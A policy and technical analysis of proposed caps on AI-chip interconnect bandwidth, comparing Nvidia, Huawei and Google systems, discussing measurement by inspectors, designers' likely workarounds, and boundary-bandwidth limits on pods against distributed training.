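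The effect of secretly rerouting 1% of the links depends on the network's design. In the earlier torus of 4,096 chips, 512 of the 12,288 links cross the narrowest cut. Rerouting 1% of the links, or 123, to cross that cut could raise its capacity by up to 24%. Rerouting would gain nothing in a non-blocking network, which already has as much bisection bandwidth as the chips can use. The sample would therefore have to be largest for machines that are legal only because of a narrow cut.

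Even with a perfect map, finding the smallest equal cut is computationally hard in general. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues note that researchers also doubt that any efficient method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true minimum. Regular designs are easier. Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta give an exact formula for a torus of any size, a problem that odd sizes had kept open for almost 20 years. No flat cut divides a 5×5×5 torus equally, for example, and its bisection is 62 links rather than the 50 given by the simpler formula for even sizes. Tomic found a fast exact method for another family of highly symmetrical networks. The formula may no longer apply if an owner rewires part of a regular machine.

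For irregular networks, partitioning software searches for equal cuts with little capacity. It may miss the cut with the least capacity, so its result is an upper bound on that minimum. One equal cut with capacity below the cap is enough to prove compliance, so if the owner can point to one, the inspector only has to verify the links and switches on that cut.

Proving a violation is harder, because every equal cut has to exceed the cap. An all-to-all benchmark can help by setting a lower bound. If *N* chips each send *r* bytes per second, the earlier formula gives a one-way bisection of at least *N* × *r* ÷ 4. In the CloudMatrix test, 256 dies each sent 54 GB/s, so the lower bound is about 3.5 TB/s if the tokens were spread evenly. The design should provide about 25 TB/s for that many dies, so the benchmark alone would leave the bisection uncertain by a factor of about seven.

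Bisection bandwidth can also miss a bottleneck around a small group of chips, because it is defined by cutting the network into equal halves. Suppose 90 chips share a fast network and ten more connect to it through one thin cable. Any equal cut has to run through the group of 90, so the bisection bandwidth is high even though the ten are almost isolated. Abdu Jyothi and colleagues recommend instead calculating throughput for a stated traffic pattern, which a computer can do efficiently. They also prove that if a network can carry all-to-all traffic at a given rate, it can carry any other pattern at half that rate or better, provided no chip sends or receives more than its own limit. An inspector who already has the full map of the network could therefore learn more from an all-to-all calculation than from the bisection bandwidth.

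### Timing random halves of the machine

"Effective bisection bandwidth" tests don't require finding the smallest cut. The tester randomly divides the machine into two halves, pairs each chip with one in the other half, and times the traffic when all the pairs communicate at once. The tester then repeats this with many random divisions and averages the results. Because every byte crosses between the halves, on a non-blocking network the test can come closer to the full bisection than an all-to-all can.

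Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2008), in *Multistage Switches are not Crossbars*, applied this idea to simulations of several large production clusters. Networks rated for full bisection bandwidth typically delivered only 55% to 60% of it. The clusters used static routing, which always sends data between two given machines along the same path, so some links were overloaded while others had spare capacity. In simulations based on real applications, the gap between rated and effective bandwidth affected performance by up to 12%. Newer networks that spread traffic over several paths may do better.

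If a law capped rated bandwidth but inspectors measured effective bandwidth, a network with about 1.7 to 1.8 times the limit could pass. The measurement also depends on the routing software, so an owner could raise or lower it without changing the cabling.

Splitting the chips into random halves also rarely produces the narrowest cut. In the 4,096-chip torus, data between random partners travels 12 hops on average. The links have enough total capacity for the two halves to exchange up to 1,024 links' worth of data in each direction, twice the true bisection of 512. The test can therefore overstate the bisection of a torus and understate that of a switched network, so it is a poor way to apply the same limit to both designs. Running it also ties up the whole machine, which interrupts the owner's work.

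### Installed capacity and enabled capacity

A machine's installed capacity is the bandwidth its hardware could carry, and its enabled capacity is the bandwidth its current settings allow, which can be much lower. *HetCCL* reports that, on servers with up to eight network cards each, bandwidth rose in proportion as the software used one, two, four or eight of them. An inspector who tested an eight-card server with only one card active would measure about an eighth of its installed network capacity.

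An owner can change some settings in seconds. For example, NVIDIA documents a single software variable that stops a program from using NVLink between servers, so that the traffic falls back to InfiniBand or Ethernet. A benchmark run with that setting would make one 72-GPU domain look like many small ones. Commands that list a server's connections, such as those in NVIDIA's *Performance and tuning*, can reveal links that a benchmark didn't use, but an outsider would still be relying on software on the owner's machine.

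Other capacity is harder to detect. By default, a host processor on CloudMatrix 384 can't directly read the memory attached to processors in other servers. Hu and colleagues made this possible without adding any links, by changing the server firmware and adding entries to the switches' address tables. This cut the time for one kind of message from 60 microseconds to between 7 and 8. A benchmark of the default system would not have shown that the hardware could do this.

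Inspectors can establish installed capacity with some confidence by counting lanes, chips and switch ports. They can send data over a link to show that it is enabled. It is much harder to show that a disabled link will stay disabled, because a test shows the link's state only at the time of the test. Cameras or seals can guard against someone connecting a cable later, but a link disabled in software needs continuous monitoring, for example by metering the traffic that leaves a group of chips.

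If a manufacturer says that some lanes are permanently disabled, checking the claim takes laboratory work. Technicians can look for blown fuses, tiny connections that the factory burns out to switch off part of a chip, and they can try to reactivate the lanes. Any lanes they reactivate have to count as available capacity. Even if they fail, someone with the manufacturer's firmware keys might still succeed. For Rubin, a laboratory could find out fairly easily whether the October cut in NVLink bandwidth came from disabling some links or slowing them all. It would be harder to find out whether anyone could restore the lost bandwidth, and doing so may require records that only Nvidia has.

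## How would each cap fall on today's machines, and how would designers respond?

A cap may restrict the wrong machine even if inspectors can measure the capped quantity accurately. Comparing Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, Huawei's Atlas 950 and a full pod of Google's Ironwood chips shows how much a cap's effect depends on its unit. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes a pod of 9,216 chips wired as a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip has 4.6 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and 1,200 GB/s of two-way bandwidth. Google publishes fewer figures for its newer training chip, the TPU 8t.

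| Quantity | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 | Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the domain | 72 | 8,192 | 9,216 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.26 × 10^18 | about 8 × 10^18 | 42.5 × 10^18 |
| Per-chip bandwidth, one-way | 1.5 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth, one-way | 108 TB/s | 8,150 TB/s | 5,530 TB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth, one-way | 54 TB/s | not published, at most 4,100 TB/s | 51 or 77 TB/s, depending on shape |
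| Bytes per million 8-bit operations, one-way | 86 | about 1,000 | 130 |

The Atlas column uses the keynote figures for the largest version and assumes that they count both directions. The machine Huawei displayed in Shanghai in July was smaller, with 1,024 chips, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026).

The Ironwood pod has two bisection figures because Google Cloud doesn't give the full pod's shape. Google builds large groups from blocks of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. The most compact pod would measure 16 × 24 × 24 chips, and the narrowest cut dividing it in half would cross 768 links, each carrying 100 GB/s one way. A longer pod of 16 × 16 × 36 chips would have only 512 links across the cut.

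The Atlas would have a bisection of 4,100 TB/s one-way if its network were non-blocking, but Epoch AI says that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network at this size. Even so, the links at the network's narrowest point would have to be oversubscribed about 75 to one for its bisection to fall to the Rubin rack's.

### One cap in each unit

The caps below are illustrative, with levels chosen to fall between the machines.

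| Cap | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 | Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip: 1.2 TB/s one-way | Over | Under | Under |
| Aggregate: 1,000 TB/s one-way | Under | Over | Over |
| Bisection: 65 TB/s one-way | Under | Almost certainly over | Over if compact, under if long |
| Ratio: 500 bytes per million 8-bit operations, one-way | Under | Over | Under |

Setting a cap at a different level would change which machines it caught, but not the order in which it reached them as it tightened. None of the four units ranks the machines by total peak arithmetic. The Ironwood pod has the most, with 34 times as much as the Rubin rack and 5 times as much as the Atlas. A per-chip cap would reach the machines in the opposite order, with the Rubin rack first and the Ironwood pod last. A cap on aggregate bandwidth or on the ratio would reach the Atlas first.

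### The same comparison at equal compute

The Atlas fills 160 cabinets, so it isn't directly comparable to a single Rubin rack. It has 75 times the rack's aggregate bandwidth, partly because it has about 6 times the arithmetic capacity and partly because it has 12 times the bandwidth per operation. Nvidia's customers also use more than one rack. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins, which would fill about 555 racks.

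The next table compares machines that can perform roughly 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. The Ironwood group is a cube of 12 × 12 × 12 chips. Google Cloud doesn't list this among its common shapes, but it fits Google's building blocks.

| Machine | Chips | Total chip bandwidth, one-way | Bisection bandwidth, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Rubin racks | 432 | 648 TB/s | 43 TB/s |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 8,150 TB/s | at most 4,100 TB/s |
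| Ironwood cube | 1,728 | 1,037 TB/s | 29 TB/s |

At equal compute, total bandwidth ranks the machines in the same order as the ratio does. But a legal cap of 1,000 TB/s on aggregate domain bandwidth would allow the six racks, because each is a separate domain with 108 TB/s one-way. The Ironwood cube would fail because it is a single domain that exceeds the cap.

The 1,024-chip Atlas does about 10^18 8-bit operations per second, somewhat less than one Rubin rack, but its one-way aggregate bandwidth is about 1,024 TB/s. The cap would catch the Atlas and let the more powerful rack through. Huawei could bring the total down to 960 TB/s by removing one 64-chip cabinet.

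Bisection gives an odder result when a cluster contains several racks. Suppose each Rubin has 0.2 TB/s one-way to a non-blocking network that joins the racks. With six racks, the cut can run between them and cross only network links, which carry 216 × 0.2 = 43 TB/s one-way. That is less than the 54 TB/s inside a single rack. With seven racks, any equal cut has to split at least one rack, so it crosses 54 TB/s of NVLink plus 50 TB/s of network capacity, or 104 TB/s in total. With eight racks, the cut can run between racks again, and the total falls to 58 TB/s. Under a cap of 65 TB/s one-way, an operator could therefore make an illegal seven-rack cluster legal by buying an eighth rack. Letting the two halves differ slightly in size would remove this anomaly.

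### How designers would respond

Only one response in the table has a direct legal precedent. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800 without changing the chips' arithmetic performance. Companies have built hardware like the other responses, but for reasons such as cost and performance, so we can only infer that they would do the same to meet a cap.

| Cap | Likely response | Existing example | Did a bandwidth cap prompt it? |
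|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip | Slower links | A800, H800, Gaudi 2 | Yes |
| Per-chip | More dies in each package | Ironwood | No |
| Aggregate | Many domains, each below the limit | Large clusters from Nvidia, Google and Huawei | No |
| Bisection | Wiring that keeps traffic local | Meta's Llama 3 cluster | No |
| Ratio | More arithmetic on each chip | Ironwood, Huawei's planned chips | No |

Designers could respond to a per-chip cap by building bigger packages, because data that moves between dies in the same package wouldn't count. Google (2025) describes Ironwood as its first TPU with two compute dies, and Google Cloud says the connection between them is six times as fast as a link to another chip. If that means a single link, the internal connection can carry as much data as all six outside links together, and none of that data would count toward the cap. Ironwood also has ten times the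 8-bit arithmetic throughput of the older TPU v5p but the same listed bandwidth between chips, 1,200 GB/s counting both directions.

Bigger packages have a drawback under a cap, though, because four dies in one package share a single bandwidth allowance, while four separate packages get one each. The large package is better when most of the traffic comes from tensor or expert parallelism, because that traffic can stay inside the package. When most of the traffic is gradients, separate packages can do as well or better. Manufacturing also limits package size. According to Epoch AI, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans to increase its largest package to about two and a half times its 2026 size by 2028.

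US export rules already address a similar problem for arithmetic. According to CSET, exporters must calculate a device's performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a company can't avoid the limits by splitting a processor into chiplets. The same method would weaken a bandwidth cap, because measuring a larger device includes more arithmetic but excludes the links inside it. Nvidia's Rubin NVL4, for example, joins four GPUs with an NVLink bridge. If a rule treated all four as one device, the NVLink traffic between them wouldn't count.

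Huawei could meet an aggregate cap of 1,000 TB/s one-way by dividing a full Atlas 950 into nine domains of up to 15 cabinets each. The building would still house chips capable of 8 × 10^18 operations per second in total. Training might be only slightly slower, judging by the earlier simulations of 128-GPU domains.

Joining domains into larger systems is already normal practice:

- Capacity's *Huawei Connect 2025 showcases AI’s future with all intelligence vision* reports plans for a cluster of 64 Atlas 950s, with a total of 524 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second.
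- Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe a network that joins more than 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods. They say that Google's software can train across more than a million chips.
- Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its older 384-chip machines, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each has about 151 TB/s one-way, far below the illustrative cap.

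Ansari points out that chip export controls rely on authorities being able to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but give them no way to do it. An aggregate cap would have the same gap, except that buyers would be combining domains instead of chips.

**Local wiring.** Designers could meet a bisection cap by making the network long and thin. Rearranging an Ironwood pod from 16 × 24 × 24 to 16 × 16 × 36 cuts its bisection bandwidth by a third, and a shape of 8 × 8 × 144 would cut it by five sixths, to about 13 TB/s one-way. The chips and the number of links stay the same, but all-to-all exchanges would slow down roughly in proportion. The cap would therefore mostly affect mixture-of-experts models, and a developer could respond by training dense models or keeping experts in smaller groups.

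The Atlas network already keeps the most bandwidth close to each chip. Epoch AI describes three levels, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full machine. Google has done the opposite with its TPU 8i, a chip designed mainly for serving models. Its chips form 36 groups, each connected directly to every other, and Gupta and Mugazambi report that this shortens the longest route in a 1,024-chip system from 16 hops to 7. If each pair of groups has one link, a cut that separates 18 groups from the other 18 crosses 324 links. The narrowest cut that halves a 1,024-chip torus of 8 × 8 × 16 crosses only 128. So at this size and with equally fast links, a bisection cap would restrict Google's serving design before its training torus.

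A designer can halve a chip's ratio of bandwidth to compute by doubling its arithmetic speed. Huawei already plans something close to this. The table uses figures from Xu and assumes that every bandwidth figure is two-way.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit operations per second | Bandwidth, one-way | Ratio, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 × 10^15 | 1.0 TB/s | 1,000 bytes per million operations |
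| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.1 TB/s | 550 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4 × 10^15 | 2.0 TB/s | 500 |

A cap of 500 bytes per million operations would ban the slowest of these chips and allow the fastest, which has four times the arithmetic throughput and twice the bandwidth. The extra throughput would help most with large batches. A ratio cap on its own can therefore encourage companies to build more capable machines.

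### What combined limits repair

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that hardware-based export controls are futile. Combining limits can close some loopholes, but only if a machine must stay under every limit to be exempt. A chip could escape the 2022 US rule by staying under just one of its two limits, and the same mistake would be serious in a rule for whole machines. A rule that restricted only systems above both 2 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second and a ratio of 500 would catch the Atlas but exempt the Ironwood pod, which has five times the arithmetic throughput.

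Suppose instead that no domain may have more than 256 chips and no chip may exceed 1.2 TB/s one-way. The Rubin rack breaks the bandwidth limit, and the other two machines break the size limit. The largest aggregate bandwidth allowed is 256 × 1.2 = 307 TB/s one-way, and a designer can't exceed it by using more but slower chips. Adding the size limit fixes the main weakness of a per-chip cap, which doesn't limit how many chips share the fast links. Designers could still use larger packages, unless the rule counts each compute die towards the 256.

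Another option is to limit each domain to 2 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second and a one-way ratio of 500 bytes per million operations. Adding arithmetic to lower the ratio would now bring a machine closer to the compute limit. Multiplying the two limits gives a maximum aggregate of 1,000 TB/s one-way, so the rule wouldn't need a separate aggregate cap. The Rubin rack would pass, the Atlas would break both limits and the Ironwood pod would break only the compute limit. Removing the ratio limit wouldn't change which of these three machines pass.

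A limit on compute alone is easier to apply. Before the US dropped its interconnect threshold for chip exports in 2023, Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS wrote in *America’s commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that such a limit is simpler than finding a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". But a compute-only limit also catches gaming chips, as the 2023 rule did. In a combined rule, bandwidth is useful mainly for telling gaming chips from data-centre chips and for deciding which chips belong to the same machine.

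Under either combined rule, an operator could still use many domains by filling a building with Rubin racks that each satisfy the limits on compute and ratio. A site with 555 racks could perform about 700 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, or 350 times the limit for one domain. Tighter limits inside each domain would make such a site less efficient, but they wouldn't stop an operator from adding domains.

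### Evidence from simulated chip designs

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, ISCA 2025) is the most relevant research on how limits reshape chips. It identifies the chip features that the US rules limit, including processing performance, bandwidth and performance density, then searches the remaining design choices for compliant chips that run language models as fast as possible.

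Compared with a restricted baseline chip, their best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill (processing the prompt) and 27% faster at decoding (generating the answer). Prefill depends heavily on arithmetic, which the rules limit directly. Decoding depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, so designers probably have more room to improve it within the limits. Designers would likely respond to an interconnect cap in the same way, by improving whatever it left unrestricted.

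Ning and Wentzlaff also tested whether adding details of a chip's architecture to the usual performance score would better predict its speed. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can run a model at very different speeds. With the best combined measure, that spread was up to 42.4 times narrower. This supports using more than one number in a rule, and they argue that such rules could restrict AI chips without restricting gaming chips. But the study covers inference rather than training, so it can't show which combination of limits would best control a cluster's training speed.

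### How fast each threshold would date

Any fixed number will mean something different after a few generations of chips. The growth rates below come from hardware released over the past four to six years.

| Quantity | Earlier system | Recent system | Average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip bandwidth, one-way | A100 (2020): 300 GB/s | Rubin (2026): 1,500 GB/s | Doubles every 2.6 years |
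| Aggregate domain bandwidth, one-way | H100 server (2022): 3.6 TB/s | Rubin rack (2026): 108 TB/s | Doubles every 10 months |
| Bisection of a torus, one-way | TPU v4 (2020): 25.6 TB/s | TPU 8t (2026): up to 160 TB/s | Doubles every 2.3 years |
| Ratio at 8 bits, one-way | A100 (2020): 481 bytes per million operations | Rubin (2026): 86 | Halves every 2.4 years |

The TPU 8t figure is an estimate. It assumes that Google wires the pod's 9,600 chips as compactly as possible and that each link is twice as fast as Ironwood's, in line with the doubling that Gupta and Mugazambi report.

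Per-chip bandwidth grows fairly steadily. Between recent Nvidia generations it rose by factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.67, so a threshold set just above the best chip on sale might last only one generation. Rubin's bandwidth is already five times the 2022 US limit.

Aggregate bandwidth changes in jumps, mostly when domains get larger, as when Nvidia went from 8 GPUs to 72. The illustrative cap of 1,000 TB/s one-way is more than nine times the Rubin rack's total, but Nvidia could pass it in one step. Epoch AI lists a 576-GPU system for 2028 with 1.8 TB/s one-way per GPU, or about 1,037 TB/s in total. If Nvidia keeps the 1.5 TB/s per GPU that it now specifies for Rubin, the total would be 864 TB/s, which is under the cap.

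The effect of an out-of-date threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold that decides which chips need an export licence will cover more and more ordinary products unless officials raise it. A cap meant to limit how powerful a machine anyone may build can be left unchanged on purpose, though with each generation of hardware operators will give up more performance to comply. CSET notes that the Biden administration expected to revise its chip rules every year, and an aggregate cap on exports would probably need revision about that often.

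By contrast, a cap on the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic would become looser over time, because arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth. The H100, released in 2022 with a ratio of 227 bytes per million 8-bit operations, would have exceeded a cap of 200. Rubin, at 86, would fall below that cap, although it does almost nine times as many 8-bit operations per second. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to cover the newest chips.

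## Would a limit on traffic leaving a group of chips work better?

Caps on a single chip or domain don't stop an operator from connecting many machines that each comply. A limit on boundary bandwidth would restrict those connections. Boundary bandwidth is the total for all links leaving a pod, which is a declared group of chips. In the earlier calculations, it also determined how quickly pods can exchange gradients. Under the limit, extra pods would therefore let an operator serve more users but contribute little to training a single model.

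Boundary bandwidth is easy to calculate. A pod with four outside links of 50 GB/s one-way has a boundary bandwidth of 200 GB/s one-way. To calculate bisection bandwidth, someone has to search the wiring for the narrowest cut through the network. With boundary bandwidth, the operator fixes the cut by declaring which chips belong to the pod, so an inspector only has to find the links that cross the pod's edge, including those for storage and management.

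### From a fixed set of chips to a switch on the network

Ansari traces one version of the idea to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on keeping communication outside a pre-authorised group of chips, or pod, below 1 GB/s. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a similar mechanism called the "Fixed Set", which lets chips communicate quickly only with others in their pod.

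A later paper by O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describes how a Fixed Set might work. A tamper-resistant component would certify the connections, and chips would test for unauthorised changes and stop working if they found any. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so a pod needs a secure way to accept replacements. The paper leaves open how large a pod should be and how much outside bandwidth it should have.

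Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the networking equipment instead, and they think this would take less than two years to develop. Ansari also considers limits on a facility's equipment achievable in the near term, but calls limits built into chips speculative.

### Setting a limit for a 405-billion-parameter model

According to Ansari, the literature lacks a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart give a worked example, which they call illustrative. It uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model during most of its training.

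1. **Gradients.** At two bytes each, 405 billion gradients take up about 810 GB. A pod has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, which requires about 131 GB/s one-way.
2. **Text.** Meta reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second, so 128 could process about 40,000. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to identify any entry in the model's vocabulary of 128,000. The pod therefore needs to receive about 85 KB/s one-way. It generates answers more slowly and needs only about 17 KB/s in the other direction.
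3. **Low-communication training.** Some training methods exchange data less often and compress it. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange data a hundredth as often and send a hundredth as much each time. That means about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s one-way.
4. **The limit.** They suggest 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s one-way. This is about one and a half times what text needs and a hundredth of what low-communication training needs.

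At the suggested limit, exchanging one ordinary set of gradients would take 75 days instead of a few seconds. A low-communication exchange would take about 18 hours instead of ten minutes.

Pipeline parallelism between pods needs less bandwidth, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model with 5,000 activations per token could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other savings made processing a hundred times faster, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

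A developer can always train inside one pod, which limits how much a boundary cap can slow training. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, or 125 pods of this size, so training the same model on a single pod would take roughly 125 times as long. Slowing the connections between pods further would make little difference to a model that fits in one pod.

A rule therefore also has to limit the size of the pod. The limit should preferably be on arithmetic speed instead of the number of chips, because a rack of 72 Rubins has about five times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of 128 H100s.

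The rule also has to specify whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole pod. If the 1 GB/s in the BIS request were a one-way limit for each chip, 128 chips could together send 128 GB/s, almost enough for an ordinary gradient exchange. A 1 GB/s limit for the whole pod would slow that exchange about 131-fold but would still allow 76 times the bandwidth that the low-communication run needs.

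### A prototype with four chips

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100s, connected by a network link of 12.5 GB/s one-way. Monitoring software on each server recorded the traffic.

| Job | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Standard training, dense and mixture-of-experts models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
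| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

The write-up doesn't specify whether these rates cover one direction or both, but a factor of two would hardly matter when training produces at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, which separated all the training jobs from all the inference jobs once the models had loaded. Video generation also stayed below the threshold, because each clip took so long to produce that little data had to move per second. A second alert went off if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour.

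The experiment supports the basic premise, but the figure for text was very low partly because the machines were lightly loaded. In one comparison, the text job handled a request every two seconds, with answers of about 500 words. A commercial service would be far busier. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU pod running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.4 MB/s for its tokens. That is above the prototype's threshold, which they say is specific to their models and cluster.

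They also list several ways the test was unrealistic. The A100s had no NVLink, the models were small, and the jobs left out common techniques for efficient inference. They didn't test reinforcement learning or non-AI uses such as weather simulation. The monitoring software ran on machines the operator controlled, so they call this version "trivially spoofable". The prototype therefore shows that ordinary training and inference produce different network traffic, but not that the method would work against an operator who wanted to cheat.

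### Why another proposal allows a thousand times more

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit of 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB/s one-way, for each pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. A traffic shaper, a network device that holds traffic to a set rate, would enforce the limit as an average over 60 seconds. This limit is 1,000 times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart suggest, and nearly 1,800 times as high per chip.

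Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what a pod needs for inference.

| Assumption | 125 KB/s proposal, one-way | 125 MB/s proposal, one-way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Allowance for encryption, formatting and retries | None | 3 times the text | 3 |
| Allowance for images sent by users | None | 11 times the text and its overhead | 11 |
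| Spare capacity | 1.5 times the need | 2.1 times the need | 1.4 |

These differences multiply to give the factor of 1,000. The first is mostly due to newer hardware and more efficient models, so Scher and Thiergart's 2024 limit would now be too low even for text. A busy pod running DeepSeek-R1 would need about 11 times that limit. The allowance for images is a choice about which services an agreement should permit. Scher and Thiergart accept that their limit might prevent some pods from producing images or video.

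Lucid's limit can be higher because its proposal has a narrower aim, covering only models too large for one pod. Its main example has 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate for today's frontier models. Training that model would take about 480 TB of memory, while a pod's GPUs have 13.5 TB, so the model would have to be spread across at least 36 pods. Intermediate results would then have to move between pods for every token.

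Without a limit, 36 pods could together train on about 432,000 tokens per second. Each pod would receive about 32 KB per token in the forward pass and another 32 KB in the backward pass, or 28 GB/s one-way. A limit of 125 MB/s would make training about 220 times slower.

Lucid would also send each user request to a randomly chosen pod, which would make it hard for one pod to pass results to a particular partner. After allowing for this and for compression, Lucid estimates that training would be at least 350 times slower, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times slower, a run that would normally take 440 pods three months would take 10,000 pods about four years.

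These estimates come from a model, not an experiment, and are in an appendix generated by Claude, an AI system. Lucid has an interest in the result because it is developing the method. At the time of the proposal, nobody had built the design or tested it against an adversary. The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Raising the limit tenfold would cut the slowdown to a tenth, and the appendix gives a figure as low as 25 if the random routing is ineffective.

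For models that do fit in a pod, Lucid's limit is much weaker. It is more than nine times the 13.1 MB/s (one-way) that Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run would need, so bandwidth alone wouldn't slow that run. Lucid says its estimates don't cover training a model of this size. Its limit could support an agreement not to build much larger models, while Scher and Thiergart's is closer to what an agreement against all large training runs would need.

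### Training methods that communicate less

Low-communication training is the most serious technical threat to a boundary limit. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group of chips trains its own copy of a model for perhaps 100 to 500 steps. The groups then exchange only the accumulated changes, instead of gradients at every step.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the long-term value of Fixed Set limits "increasingly questionable" for this reason. It cites Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for training about a hundredfold while producing models of similar quality. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

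Scher and Thiergart reply that training with ordinary gradients needs 1.5 million times the bandwidth of text in their example, so even after a 10,000-fold saving it would need about 150 times as much. The 10,000-fold figure is a guess, made by multiplying two separate results. One is DiLoCo's less frequent exchanges, which worked well for a model with 150 million parameters but slightly less well for one with 1.1 billion. The other is 117-fold compression, which researchers had shown only for fine-tuning, where developers adjust a model that is already trained.

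But newer models narrow the gap between training and inference traffic. Gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would need about 134 GB/s one-way if each step took ten seconds, and a 10,000-fold reduction would bring that down to 13 MB/s. A busy pod serving the same model needs about 1.4 MB/s, so the gap is only about ninefold. A limit that slowed such training a hundredfold would also slow inference, unless the operator compressed the text. Scher and Thiergart expect text to compress well.

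The prototype had similar results. Low-communication training cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts of traffic were still easy to distinguish from inference, and the monitoring software raised an alert. Detecting a run is easier than preventing it, though. At a hard limit of 1 MB/s, transferring the standard run's data would take almost four months, and the low-communication run's about 28 hours. The standard run appears to have lasted about an hour and a half without a limit, so the low-communication version would have taken roughly 20 times as long under the limit. That is a substantial delay, but much less than the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart were aiming for.

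Regulators would have to review the limit as training methods improve, and they may not be able to keep lowering it without harming inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using the limit only alongside measures that track or limit total computing.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

A boundary limit is based on the communication needs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into inference, which generates answers for the model to learn from. Developers also rely on inference when they use one model to write training data for another. A pod can do inference with little outside bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart warn that if such work came to make up most of training, a boundary limit might not slow training much.

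The limit would still restrict part of reinforcement learning, because the pods that generate answers periodically need updated copies of the model, which can be as large as a full set of gradients. But some methods change only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so they require sending much less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and these methods for future research.

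Lucid doesn't try to cover reinforcement learning inside a single pod. It treats the traffic limit as a first stage, to be followed by "recomputation", in which a verifier repeats some of the pod's work to check what it was doing. Recomputation could catch kinds of training that can't be detected from traffic volume, but the operator and the verifier would both have to trust a facility with the model and its users' data. Enforcing a traffic limit only requires counting bytes, so the data can stay encrypted.

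### Loading models and running services

A pod that never trains still has to receive a model before it can serve anyone. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 KB/s one-way would take about 75 days. Lucid's limit of 125 MB/s would cause much less delay, since a 6 TB model would load in about 13 hours.

Scher and Thiergart would allow a short period of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead suggest that the operator first copy the model to a server that the verifier trusts. The server confirms that the operator may use the model and then passes it to the pod. This requires more equipment than a timed exception, but it checks both the content and the amount of data entering the pod.

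The limit would also change how companies run AI services. Under Lucid's design, a pod could only receive requests and return answers. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would do it and send the result back as a new request. Lucid expects this to be fairly easy for text services but disruptive for researchers who need to change software or inspect a running job. Random routing could also slow responses when demand is high. An inference service could probably adapt, but adapting a laboratory's experimental cluster would be much harder.

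### What inspectors would have to check

A boundary limit works only if all data leaving the pod goes through the declared links. Someone has to inspect the machines for undeclared network equipment, watch for later changes and make sure the approved devices are genuine. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, random visits and monitoring of the supply chain for networking equipment. They also suggest shielding pods against radio signals, because a wireless link could carry far more than 125 KB/s.

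These checks cost money and require access to the building, which a government may refuse, but they mostly use existing technology. Two countries that distrust each other's equipment could each install a limiter on the same line, as Lucid suggests. Traffic would have to pass through both, so either country could enforce the limit without relying on the other's device.

### Monitoring a site and controlling a sale

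A limit on boundary bandwidth is useful for showing that a site's pods are not training a large model together. It can't show which model a pod is serving or rule out a smaller training run inside the pod. An operator could accept the limit voluntarily to reassure a rival, or a treaty could require it.

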